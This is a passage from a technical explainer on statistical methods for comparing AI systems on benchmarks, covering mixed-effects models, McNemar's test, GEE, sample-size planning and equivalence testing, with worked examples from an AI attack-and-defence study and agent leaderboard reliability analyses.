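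In this version, the estimated standard deviation of the machine-specific gaps is about 42 points. If that estimate is right, access would be easier than patching on roughly a third of machines. The estimate is very uncertain with 19 machines, but it suggests that the gap varies a lot between machines, which the average doesn't show.

Leaving out a random effect can also make the standard error larger. In the comparison of six language models on MMLU-Pro, Mandujano Reyes first included a random intercept for each subject but none for each question. The standard error of a difference between two models was then about as large as in an unpaired test. Adding an intercept for each question reduced it to about that of a paired test. Every model answers questions in every subject, so the subject intercept does little to reduce this standard error, and nearly all the benefit of pairing comes from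 the question intercept.

The number of random effects therefore doesn't reliably indicate how conservative a model is. For each thing the researchers sampled, an analyst should ask whether the difference of interest could vary with it and whether the data contain enough repeated observations to show whether it does.

### Where estimation breaks down

To fit the logistic model, software has to average the probability of the data over all possible values of the random effects. This average has no exact formula, so programs approximate it. The approximation is worst when each group has only a few yes/no outcomes, and a pair has only two.

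Estimated variances are often exactly zero, which is a more visible problem. In the linear versions above, the variances for match and pair are both zero or very close to it. Only four machines appeared twice, so it is hard to tell an easy match from an easy machine. Within matches, the team that got in was no more likely than its opponent to patch, because the matches on Jayne and Juggler cancel out here too. Matches and teams may still make a difference, but 23 matches are too few to measure it.

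lme4 calls this a singular fit and prints a message that is easy to ignore. Mandujano Reyes ran into it in a simulation with clusters built into the data. The model put both variances at zero and became an ordinary regression that showed no clustering at all.

An estimated pair variance of zero can also hide negative correlation, because a random intercept can only represent positive correlation within pairs. For initial access and complete defence, the correlation is −0.27. A model with a random intercept for each pair therefore estimates the pair variance as zero and gives the same result as the unpaired analysis, an odds ratio of 2.2 with a p-value of 0.13. The conditional method gives an odds ratio of 13/7, or 1.9, with a p-value of 0.19. The mild conditions under which the two methods agree do not hold here. Ignoring the pairing is anti-conservative when the correlation is negative,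 and switching to a mixed-effects model with a random intercept does not correct this.

Logistic models also fail when outcomes are too one-sided, which statisticians call separation. If one agent wins all the discordant pairs, the estimated odds ratio is infinite. The software then reports a very large estimate with an even larger standard error. The usual p-value is based on the estimate divided by its standard error, so it comes out near 1 even when the evidence for a difference is strong.

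Tennenbaum and Kapelner give what looks like an example. They used a long-running study of heart disease in the American town of Framingham and compared each of 2,971 patients with themselves about 12 years later. Only 253 pairs were discordant. Conditional logistic regression, with eight other health measures included, estimated the effect of ageing as 26.57 on the log odds scale, an odds ratio of about 350 billion, with a p-value of 0.9995. Separation seems a more likely cause of this failure than the one they give, which is that the method discards the other 91% of the pairs. The outcome was whether a patient had ever developed heart disease, which can't change from yes to no, so presumably all 253 discordant pairs changed in the same direction. McNemar's exact test would still have worked on such data.

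In the Hack The Box data, every team on Circus, Illogical and Uriel patched something and none broke in, while on six other machines no team succeeded at anything. A model with fixed effects for each machine would have infinite estimates for all nine. Random effects avoid this by pulling the estimates for extreme machines towards the average.

The p-values are approximate even when the model fits without trouble. For the linear version with a slope by match, the t distribution with 22 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.030, while the normal distribution gives 0.021. With unbalanced data, the right number of degrees of freedom is uncertain, and linear models rely on the Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger approximation. Standard software for logistic mixed models offers neither and uses the normal distribution.

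Tennenbaum and Kapelner simulated how some of these methods behave with few pairs. One member of each pair received a treatment, and the two members had nearly identical background characteristics, only some of which the analyst could see. Each figure below comes from 10,000 simulated studies tested at the 5% significance level. The detection rates are for a true within-pair odds ratio of about 1.65.

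| Method | False positives, 50 pairs | Detections, 50 pairs | False positives, 250 pairs | Detections, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional logistic regression | 1.6% | 7.8% | 4.9% | 54% |
| Mixed-effects model | 2.8% | 11.5% | 4.1% | 57% |
| Generalized estimating equations | 5.5% | 17.6% | 5.4% | 60% |

With 50 pairs, the first two methods were very conservative and missed most real differences. The table is for data that followed the logistic model. In a second set of simulations with a more irregular relationship, the false-positive rates with 50 pairs were 4.2%, 4.6% and 5.4%, so how conservative the methods are depends a lot on the data. The simulated pairs were also independent, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison for pairs nested in a couple of dozen matches.

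### Remedies and what they cost

A prior is a probability distribution that expresses which values are plausible before we see the data. It can keep a variance away from zero and an odds ratio away from infinity. Firth's correction is one of the mildest versions, and *The case-crossover design via penalized regression* includes it among its methods for paired medical data. For a simple paired table, it amounts to adding half a pair to each discordant count. The odds ratio for access and patching becomes 17.5/5.5, or 3.2. A split of 22 to 0 would give 45 instead of infinity.

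In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that fits mixed-effects models to AI evaluations, with priors on all the parameters. They recommend it especially when there are fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The advantage comes from partial pooling, which uses results from similar groups to inform the estimate for a group with few results. The drawbacks they acknowledge include having to choose the priors and run a series of checks that the fitting algorithm has worked.

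Partial pooling stabilises the estimate for each machine, but 19 machines are too few to estimate the variance between them well. The prior for that variance will noticeably affect the conclusion, so researchers should report how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

Priors can also raise the false-positive rate. Tennenbaum and Kapelner propose using the concordant pairs, which the conditional method ignores, to learn about the background characteristics, then using those estimates as a prior when analysing the discordant pairs. With 50 pairs, this raised the detection rate from 7.8% to 16.8%, with a false-positive rate of 5.5%. But the false-positive rate was 6.8% in the more irregular simulations, and a more flexible prior raised it above 8% even in the simple ones.

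Bootstrapping replaces the approximate p-value or interval with one from repeated simulation. One version draws whole machines at random, with replacement, and refits the model each time. With 19 machines, a typical draw contains only 12 different ones, and about 4% of draws contain none of the three on which patching did best. Another version generates new data from a fitted model in which the roles are equally successful and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. This second version works better with few clusters but inherits any mistake in the fitted model, including a variance wrongly estimated as zero. Both require thousands of fits, some of which will fail.

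The simplest remedy is to use a test based on the design instead of a model. The sign-flip test by machine gives a p-value of 0.135 for access and patching, close to the 0.14 from the linear model with a slope by machine. It doesn't require estimating variances and can't fail to converge. But it gives only a p-value, assumes that the machine totals are symmetric under the null hypothesis, and can't adjust for other variables. It still seems like the best main analysis for a single comparison of this size, and the mixed-effects model can be used to describe how results vary.

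### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) are the main alternative to mixed-effects models for clustered yes/no outcomes. They model only the average success rates and have no random effects. The method estimates these rates using a rough guess at how outcomes within a cluster are correlated. It then calculates standard errors from the observed variation between clusters, so they are valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong. GEE also allows negative correlation within a cluster, which a random intercept doesn't.

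GEE estimates the population-wide odds ratio. For access and patching, the basic version, which starts from the guess that outcomes are independent, gives the 3.02 from the unpaired table and corrects only its standard error:

| Cluster | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 3.02 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.009 |
| Match | 3.02 | 1.1 to 7.9 | 0.025 |
| Machine | 3.02 | 0.99 to 9.2 | 0.053 |

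These p-values are lower than those from the sign-flip test (0.017, 0.049 and 0.135). For matches and machines, this is partly because GEE's cluster-robust standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. Small-sample corrections exist, and a GEE analysis with 19 or 23 clusters should include one. In Tennenbaum and Kapelner's simulations, GEE's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% with 50 pairs, but each pair was its own cluster.

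GEE also detected more differences than the other methods in those simulations. Tennenbaum and Kapelner caution against concluding that GEE is simply better, because it estimates the effect on a whole population, while the others estimate the effect on a given individual. The distinction matters less when testing whether there is any difference. Sjölander and colleagues show that, for matched pairs, tests based on the two odds ratios have the same power in large samples. GEE is a good choice when the question is about overall success rates and there are many clusters, but it doesn't show how much tasks or machines vary.

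### When the model is worth its assumptions

With two systems, one run per task and no missing results, a mixed-effects model adds little to McNemar's test. The linear version of the model reproduces the paired t test, and the logistic version usually reproduces the ratio of discordant pairs. The model becomes useful in more complicated designs.

Six models form 15 pairs, and a separate McNemar test for each pair would ignore the other four models' results, which also provide information about task difficulty. One mixed-effects model can test whether the six models differ at all and then compare them with each other. These comparisons still need a correction for multiple testing. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation of four equally good models, six uncorrected paired tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time.

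McNemar's test needs a single result per agent and task, but a mixed-effects model can use every run. In a formula such as `success ~ agent + (1 + agent | task)`, the random slope for `agent` separates how much the difference between agents varies across tasks from random variation between runs. If researchers leave out the slope, the model treats repeated runs of one task almost like new tasks.

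If one agent crashes on a task, McNemar's test excludes the whole pair, while a mixed-effects model can still use the other agent's result. Using it is valid only if the crash is unrelated to how the agent would have done, given everything else in the model. Agents are more likely to crash or run out of time on hard tasks, so counting such runs as failures is often better.

A mixed-effects model can include other variables, such as task type. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on 251 finance questions: 100 about a company's own accounts, 126 about public companies and 25 requests for a company profile. Its linear model was `score ~ provider * task type + (1 | question)`, in which the asterisk allows the gap between systems to differ by type of question. The fitted model gives comparisons of the systems within each type and overall, with equal weight for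 each type. McNemar's test would need a separate analysis for each type, and the largest type would have the most weight in the overall result.

A similar model could test whether the gap between attack and defence depends on the kind of flaw. Both agents in a pair face the same kind of flaw, so any effect it has equally on both cancels out, but the model could still estimate its effect on the gap. The Hack The Box data have too few machines to estimate this reliably, with only 19 spread across several kinds of flaw.

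Pauli and colleagues also made it a rule to flag and leave out any model that did not converge or that had fewer than five results for a system. Such rules are useful, but they should include a fallback analysis, because models tend to fail when results are sparse or one-sided, and a one-sided result may be the most important one in the study.

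## What have mixed-effects models shown about AI benchmarks?

Mixed-effects models separate the variation in benchmark results by source, such as differences between questions or models and chance differences between runs. Researchers have used them to work out whether a score would be similar on other questions of the same kind, and how much of an agent's score is due to its language model rather than the software around it.

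### The benchmark's own questions and questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the success rate it would have on all similar questions. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages).

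The best estimates of the two accuracies are often similar, but generalized accuracy is more uncertain. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same question differently next time. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

Evaluators usually calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that this makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide because it treats a fixed set of questions as a random sample. The interval for generalized accuracy is valid but wider than necessary. On GPQA-Diamond, asking each question several times and averaging the scores gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the usual method, and a logistic mixed-effects model gave the narrowest.

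Two models can differ in benchmark accuracy without a detectable difference in generalized accuracy. Suppose both models answer 100 questions 20 times each. On half of the questions, the first model is right 80% of the time and the second 50%. On the other half, the first is right 50% of the time and the second 70%. The first model is therefore 5 percentage points better on average.

If we care only about these 100 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points and the difference is clearly significant. To generalize to similar questions, we also have to allow for the chance that another sample of 100 would contain fewer that suit the first model. This raises the standard error to 2.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 10.7 points. More runs can't bring the standard error below 2.5 points, because they don't add questions.

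Benchmark accuracy is enough to check whether an update has made a model worse on a fixed test suite, but claims that one model is better than another are usually about generalized accuracy. The Hack The Box result depended on a similar choice, since it was significant when clustered by match but not when clustered by machine.

Mixed-effects models can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". According to NIST, results on "Penguins in a Table" varied less between runs on the same question but more between questions than results on "Formal Fallacies". Extra questions should therefore help more on "Penguins in a Table", and extra runs should help more on "Formal Fallacies".

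### Fifteen comparisons between six models

Mandujano Reyes tested six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, and they scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. With a random effect for subject alone, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding an effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the paired test.

Of the 15 possible comparisons, 5 were significant at the 5% level in uncorrected paired tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This lowered the cutoff to 0.0033, and only 3 differences remained significant. In the simulation with four equally good models, the correction reduced the chance of finding a false difference from 19% to 4%.

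The mixed-effects model with the question effect kept only two of the three. The third comparison, between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, had a p-value of 0.0034. Mandujano Reyes takes this as a sign that a borderline ranking can depend on which of two sound methods a researcher chooses.

The disagreement disappears with Holm's correction, which gives the same guarantee against false positives as Bonferroni's but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the second smallest with 0.05/14 and the third with 0.05/13. The third threshold is 0.0038, so the p-value of 0.0034 passes.

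Either way, the order of most of the models is uncertain. Mistral-7B-v0.1 came first but was only 1.3 points ahead of the second model, about one standard error.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that their Bayesian models need no such correction, because one model estimates all the differences together. Partial pooling pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which should reduce the number of false differences. But how much it does so depends on the priors and the data, and pooling doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

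The Bayesian model comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has effects for the language model, the domain and the benchmark, but none for the question, so it doesn't account for both language models answering the same questions. This probably made no difference to the conclusions, because the important gaps were large. On the coding benchmark DS-1000, for example, the 95% intervals for the two language models were 34–40% and 47–53%. A question effect could matter a lot when the gap is as small as those between Mandujano Reyes's models.

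### Reasoning effort on GAIA

Luettgau and colleagues also analysed an agent benchmark, GAIA, which has 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran o1 and o3-mini with different amounts of reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 without reasoning. The data contain 11,650 runs, but only about ten per task in each setting. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed.

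The statistical model predicts the log odds of success by adding up effects for the language model, the difficulty level, the reasoning effort and the task. A beta-binomial layer lets the actual success probability vary around this prediction, so a language model can do better or worse on a particular task than expected from its other results.

This layer acts like a few extra runs. Suppose the rest of the model predicts a 40% chance of success, and the layer has the weight of one run. A task with no successes in ten runs then gets an estimate of 0.4/11, or about 4%, instead of 0%, and a task with ten successes gets 95% instead of 100%. If each task had only two runs, the estimates would be 13% and 80%. The data determine most of the layer's weight, but Luettgau and colleagues also had to choose priors for it and for the other effects.

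The prior for the effect of reasoning is fairly loose, allowing one step up in effort to multiply or divide the odds of success by about 7. The prior for the standard deviation between difficulty levels is much tighter, with a 95% probability that it is below 0.2 on the log odds scale. A difference of 0.2 would raise a 50% success rate only to 55%. This seems too small for levels that run from easy to hard, though the task effects can absorb some of the difference.

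The results suggest that more reasoning helped o3-mini at all three levels of difficulty and o1 on easy and medium tasks, with no clear effect for o1 on hard tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, Luettgau and colleagues report effects no different from zero. However, these two models never ran with reasoning, so the data can't show whether it would help them. Their estimates are probably near zero because the prior is centred there.

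### Do agent leaderboards rank models or systems?

A language model needs a scaffold to work as an agent. The scaffold is the software that keeps track of the task, gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination of a model and a scaffold a system, and asks whether benchmarks rank systems and models equally reliably.

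Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for which researchers at Princeton ran 54 models with 13 scaffolds in almost 30,000 runs. (Hardy and colleagues count each reasoning setting as a separate model.) The other 13 come from the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks, and each has too few tasks for a separate analysis.

Their main measure is the generalizability coefficient:

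$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{signal} + \text{noise}}$$

The signal is the variance of the differences that the ranking should capture, and the noise is the variance of everything else that can change the order. A coefficient of 1 means the ranking would be the same with other tasks and scaffolds, and 0 means it is pure noise. The coefficient is also the squared correlation between the scores we observe and the scores we would get by averaging over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind, so a coefficient of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

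For ranking models on one benchmark with $n_t$ tasks and $n_s$ scaffolds, the formula is

$$E\rho^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_s} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_t n_s}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MT}^2$ measures how much some models suit particular tasks, $\sigma_{MS}^2$ measures the same for scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ measures the remaining noise. The formula leaves out task difficulty that all models share, because it doesn't affect their ranking. The variances come from a Bayesian logistic mixed-effects model, so they are on the log odds scale.

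Adding tasks reduces the second and fourth terms in the denominator but not the third. If a model scores well because it happens to suit the scaffold, it will keep that advantage no matter how many tasks we add.

For ranking systems, a good match between model and scaffold counts as signal, as do overall differences between scaffolds. All the remaining noise then shrinks with more tasks. The table gives the median estimates for the nine leaderboard benchmarks:

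| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
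| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The ranking of systems is reliable on every benchmark, with coefficients from 0.94 to 0.99. The coefficients for models range from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks, to 0.84 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has 45, and are only weakly related to the number of tasks. Even unlimited tasks would raise them by at most 0.10, on τ-bench Airline.

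On Online-Mind2Web, the noise that depends on the scaffold is more than five times the variance between models (recalculated from the last column). Doubling the number of scaffolds would halve this noise and raise the limit from 0.15 to about 0.27. This would help more than adding unlimited tasks, but the ranking would still be far from reliable.

Scaffolds also affect which tasks a model solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model, after allowing for how difficult each task is and how good each model and scaffold is overall. One scaffold can therefore solve different tasks from another without getting a better total score.

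This limits what a paired comparison of two models can show. When both models attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold, McNemar's test can establish that one system, meaning a model with that scaffold, is better than the other. The p-value doesn't account for uncertainty about whether the models would rank the same way with a different scaffold. Adding tasks makes the comparison of these two systems more precise but doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

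### Pooling benchmarks

Models can also suit particular benchmarks, so a ranking of general ability should draw on several. Hardy and colleagues fitted one model to all nine leaderboard benchmarks to see how much this helps. The standard deviation between models was 0.78 on the log odds scale. Three other sources of variation can change the order of models however many tasks each benchmark has:

| Source | Standard deviation | Variance, one benchmark | Variance, nine benchmarks |
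|---|---|---|---|
| Model suits the benchmark | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Model suits the scaffold | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Model suits the scaffold on that benchmark | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Total | | 0.70 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are recalculations for a single scaffold. The variance between models is 0.78² = 0.61. With unlimited tasks, the coefficient is 0.61/(0.61 + 0.70) = 0.46 for one benchmark and 0.61/(0.61 + 0.19) = 0.76 for nine. Hardy and colleagues estimate 0.44 and 0.75 when the total number of tasks is the same, so nearly all of the improvement comes from spreading the tasks across more benchmarks.

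This could save a lot of money. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 for $8,144. They also drew random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full one. The top model was the same in 83% of the samples. (This shows that the smaller test reproduces the full ranking, not that the full ranking is right.)

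### How much rests on the assumptions

All of these results come from statistical models that could be wrong, and the extra precision of a mixed-effects model comes partly from its assumptions. How much this matters depends on whether there is another way to get the answer.

Mandujano Reyes's results are the easiest to check, because the paired tests give nearly the same standard errors without assuming that question effects are normally distributed. The Friedman test, which uses ranks instead of scores, also rejects the hypothesis that all six models are equally accurate (p = 0.0005).

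Keller and colleagues tested their approach on real benchmarks and on simulated data, where the true accuracy is known. NIST reports that a well-specified mixed-effects model gives similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods, with less uncertainty. It matters that the model is well specified, because similar estimates on real data don't show that the narrower intervals are right, and a simulation shows this only for data like the simulated data. When a conclusion holds only with the narrower intervals, the intervals from simpler methods are a sensible fallback.

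Generalized accuracy also assumes that a benchmark's questions resemble a random sample of some wider set, but benchmark builders rarely choose questions at random. The Harbor Index, for instance, consists of 82 tasks selected from more than 6,000 candidates by filtering for difficulty and quality. A result that generalizes from such a set applies to tasks that would have passed the same filters, and those tasks may not be typical of real work.

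Luettgau and colleagues compared several versions of their GAIA model using WAIC, a criterion that estimates how well a model would predict new data. The beta-binomial version with reasoning effort did better than the same model without the beta-binomial layer, and better than a model with neither the layer nor reasoning effort. They count the result as evidence that reasoning effort matters, but the second comparison changes both the layer and reasoning effort. Comparing two beta-binomial models, one with reasoning effort and one without, would better isolate its effect.

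Luettgau and colleagues defend priors mainly by arguing that researchers state them openly, so others can criticise them. That is a good reason to publish priors, but it doesn't show how much these priors matter, and they don't report how the GAIA results change under different ones. With thousands of runs, the overall effects of reasoning on o1 and o3-mini are probably not very sensitive to the prior, but the estimates for single tasks are likely to be more sensitive.

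Hardy and colleagues did the most checking, and they also had the hardest quantity to estimate. They estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, which gives very little information about how much scaffolds vary. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.58.

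The fitting method also matters. For SciCode, the variances from an ordinary logistic mixed-effects model imply a limit of around 0.95 or higher with unlimited tasks (recalculated), compared with 0.84 from the Bayesian model. Hardy and colleagues prefer the Bayesian model because ordinary software can push small variances towards zero when data are sparse. This is a good reason, but it means the individual coefficients are rough.

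It follows directly from the formula that adding tasks can't remove noise that comes from the scaffold, but the size of that noise is an estimate. When Hardy and colleagues left out one benchmark at a time, the results were generally stable, but dropping CORE-Bench Hard noticeably reduced the reliability of the pooled ranking. Most of that benchmark's contribution came from a single scaffold. Leaving out any one language model made little difference.

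The coefficients also depend on which models are compared. If the models are about equally good, even a well-made benchmark will rank them unreliably, so a low coefficient does not necessarily mean the benchmark is poorly made.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of model ability against rankings on four other agent benchmarks. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau was 0.79 for the mixed-effects estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. The mixed-effects estimates agreed more closely with all four rankings, but each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

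## How many pairs does a comparison need, and what does a non-significant result show?

A comparison can be non-significant because the two systems are about equally good, or because there were too few pairs to tell them apart. The p-value doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, we need to know how large a difference the study could have detected.

(All figures for the Hack The Box study in this section are recalculations from the match results, except where the text says that Balassone and colleagues reported them.)

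### At least six discordant pairs

The exact McNemar test treats discordant pairs as coin tosses, so the strongest possible result is that all of them go the same way. With five discordant pairs, this has a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625. With six, it is 2/64, or 0.031. A study with fewer than six discordant pairs therefore can't reach significance at the 5% level, however many pairs it has in total. (The mid-p version needs five and the chi-square version four.)

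With more discordant pairs, the split can be less lopsided:

| Discordant pairs | Most even significant split | Winner's share | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 and 6 | 100% | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1 and 9 | 90% | 0.021 |
| 22 | 5 and 17 | 77% | 0.017 |
| 50 | 17 and 33 | 66% | 0.033 |
| 100 | 39 and 61 | 61% | 0.035 |

If two agents get different results on one task in ten, a benchmark needs 60 tasks to produce six discordant pairs on average. With six discordant pairs, the same agent has to win all of them for the difference to be significant.

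### From the discordant rate to the number of pairs

Two quantities determine how many pairs a study needs. One is the discordant rate $p_d$, the share of pairs in which exactly one outcome is a success. The other is the target difference $\delta$, the smallest gap between the success rates that the researchers want to be able to detect. If a pair scores +1 when only the first outcome is a success, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise, the variance of the scores is $p_d - \delta^2$. The required number of independent pairs is then

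$$N^* = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all studies would miss significance by chance. A true difference 0.84 standard errors larger raises the share of studies that reach significance from 50% to 80%, the usual target for power.

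| Discordant rate | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points | To detect 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 307 | 71 | Not possible |
| 20% | 621 | 150 | 32 |
| 40% | 1,248 | 307 | 71 |

Halving the target difference roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. Two success rates can't differ by 20 points if only 10% of pairs are discordant, because the difference can't exceed the share of discordant pairs.

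The formula is an approximation that underestimates how many pairs a very small study needs. If the discordant rate is 20% and every discordant pair goes the same way, the exact test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance. A study with 32 pairs has a 64% chance of producing that many, and an 80% chance takes 39 pairs.

The number of pairs a comparison needs depends more on how often the two systems disagree than on how difficult the benchmark is. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) compared language models with compressed versions of themselves, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. GPQA has harder questions than MMLU, but the typical discordant rate was 4.8% on GPQA and 14.0% on MMLU, so a comparison on MMLU needs about three times as many questions.

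Before a study, researchers have to guess the discordant rate, ideally from a pilot. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, which covers planning comparisons of two medical tests on the same patients, gives a lower limit for this rate, the difference between the two success rates, and an upper limit, the rate we would get if the outcomes were independent.

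That upper limit assumes that the outcomes are not negatively correlated, so the discordant rate can exceed it when agents compete. For initial access and complete defence on the same machine, the limit would be 35%, but the actual discordant rate was 43%. A plan based on the limit would have included about 150 pairs to detect the observed gap, but 193 are needed at the actual rate.

### What the 46 pairs could detect

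The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It is 2.8 times the standard error. For access and patching, the standard error is 9.4 percentage points if all 46 pairs are independent, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 26 points. Clustering by machine raises the standard error to 13.3 points and the minimum detectable effect to about 37. (It is closer to 39 after allowing for there being only 19 machines.)

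| Comparison | Observed gap (points) | Detectable, independent pairs | Detectable, clustered by machine | Independent pairs needed for observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and access | 26 | 26 | 37 | 48 |
| Access and complete defence | 13 | 27 | 36 | 193 |
| Access and operational defence | 4 | 24 | 36 | about 1,440 |

For the two stricter kinds of defence, the table pairs each attack with the defence of the machine it targeted.

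Even on the most favourable assumption, the study was slightly too small to reliably detect a gap the size of its headline finding, and far too small to detect the other two gaps. If the true gap between attack and complete defence were 15 points, a study with 46 independent pairs would fail to produce a significant result about two times in three.

Significant results from small studies also tend to exaggerate the true difference. With a standard error of 9.4 points, an estimate has to be above roughly 18 points to be significant. If the true advantage of patching were 15 points, every significant result in favor of patching would overstate it.

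The platform's closure, more than money, prevented a larger study. Balassone and colleagues reported model costs of $194 for the 23 matches, with a few values missing, or about $8 a match. At that rate, the 97 matches needed for 193 pairs would have cost around $800.

### The claim of near-parity

Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between initial access and either of the two stricter kinds of defence. They say this suggests "comparable performance", and later that the results "indicate near-parity under pressure". They also present the results as a counterpoint to claims that AI favours attackers.

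Their confidence intervals don't support this reading. In the table below, positive numbers mean the attack succeeded more often. The first column shows their reported results, and the other two account for pairing and for machines.

| Compared with access | Reported | Paired | Clustered by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | −3.6 to 29.7 | −5.6 to 31.7 | −13.7 to 39.8 |
| Operational defence | −13.6 to 22.3 | −12.6 to 21.3 | −22.5 to 31.2 |

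The reported interval for complete defence includes a small defender advantage, no difference, and an attacker advantage of almost 30 points. The best single estimate is a 13-point attacker advantage, based on 13 successful attacks and 7 successful complete defences. These results are consistent with the belief that AI favours attackers. For operational defence, the estimate is close to zero, but the interval includes gaps of more than 20 points in favour of attack and more than 13 in favour of defence.

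Using Fisher's test makes the problem worse. Balassone and colleagues chose it because it makes differences harder to find. That is a reasonable precaution when claiming that a difference exists, but it also favors a conclusion of no difference.

For example, suppose complete defence had succeeded 5 times instead of 7. Fisher's test would still have found no significant difference from the 13 intrusions (p = 0.064), while the uncorrected chi-square test on the same unpaired table would have found one (p = 0.036). Fisher's test would have found a significant difference only if complete defence had succeeded 4 times or fewer, less than a third as often as attack.

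Their narrower conclusion, that the effectiveness of defence depends on how one defines success, is much better supported. The drop from 25 patches to 11 operational defences supports it whether or not attack and defence are equally effective.

### Testing for equivalence

To show that two success rates are about equal, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that they would consider unimportant. Their null hypothesis is then that the true difference is at least that large, instead of being zero, and they have to reject it.

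The standard method is known as TOST, for "two one-sided tests". One test checks whether the difference is below the upper margin, and the other whether it is above the lower one. Both have to be significant at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely within the margins. (The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves out 5% on one side.)

For access and operational defence, the paired 90% interval runs from −9.9 to 18.6 points, so the data can establish equivalence only within a margin of about 19 points. For complete defence, the interval runs from −2.6 to 28.7 points, so the margin would have to be about 29 points. Attack succeeded 28% of the time, so with a 29-point margin, a defence that never succeeded would count as equivalent to it. Clustering by machine raises the margins to about 27 and 35 points.

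A margin of 10 points might be more useful. If the true difference between access and operational defence were zero, showing equivalence within that margin with 80% probability would take about 300 independent pairs. If the true difference were 4 points, it would take about 595, because that difference is only 6 points from the edge of the margin.

Margins are often missing elsewhere too. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with published results for each question on the tasks in the claim.

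In one of Singh's experiments, two compression methods scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, but 9.1% of answers were right only with the first method and 8.5% only with the second. Two systems can therefore have almost the same success rate but succeed on different tasks, which matters to a user who relies on particular ones.

Singh estimates that showing equivalence within 2 points at that discordant rate with 80% power would take 2,730 problems. This looks too low, because when the true difference is zero, the test can fail at either margin, and the 20% risk of failure has to be split between them. The formula should therefore use 1.28 instead of Singh's 0.84. Recalculating with 1.28 gives about 3,780 problems, and by the same calculation 2,730 would give only about 60% power.

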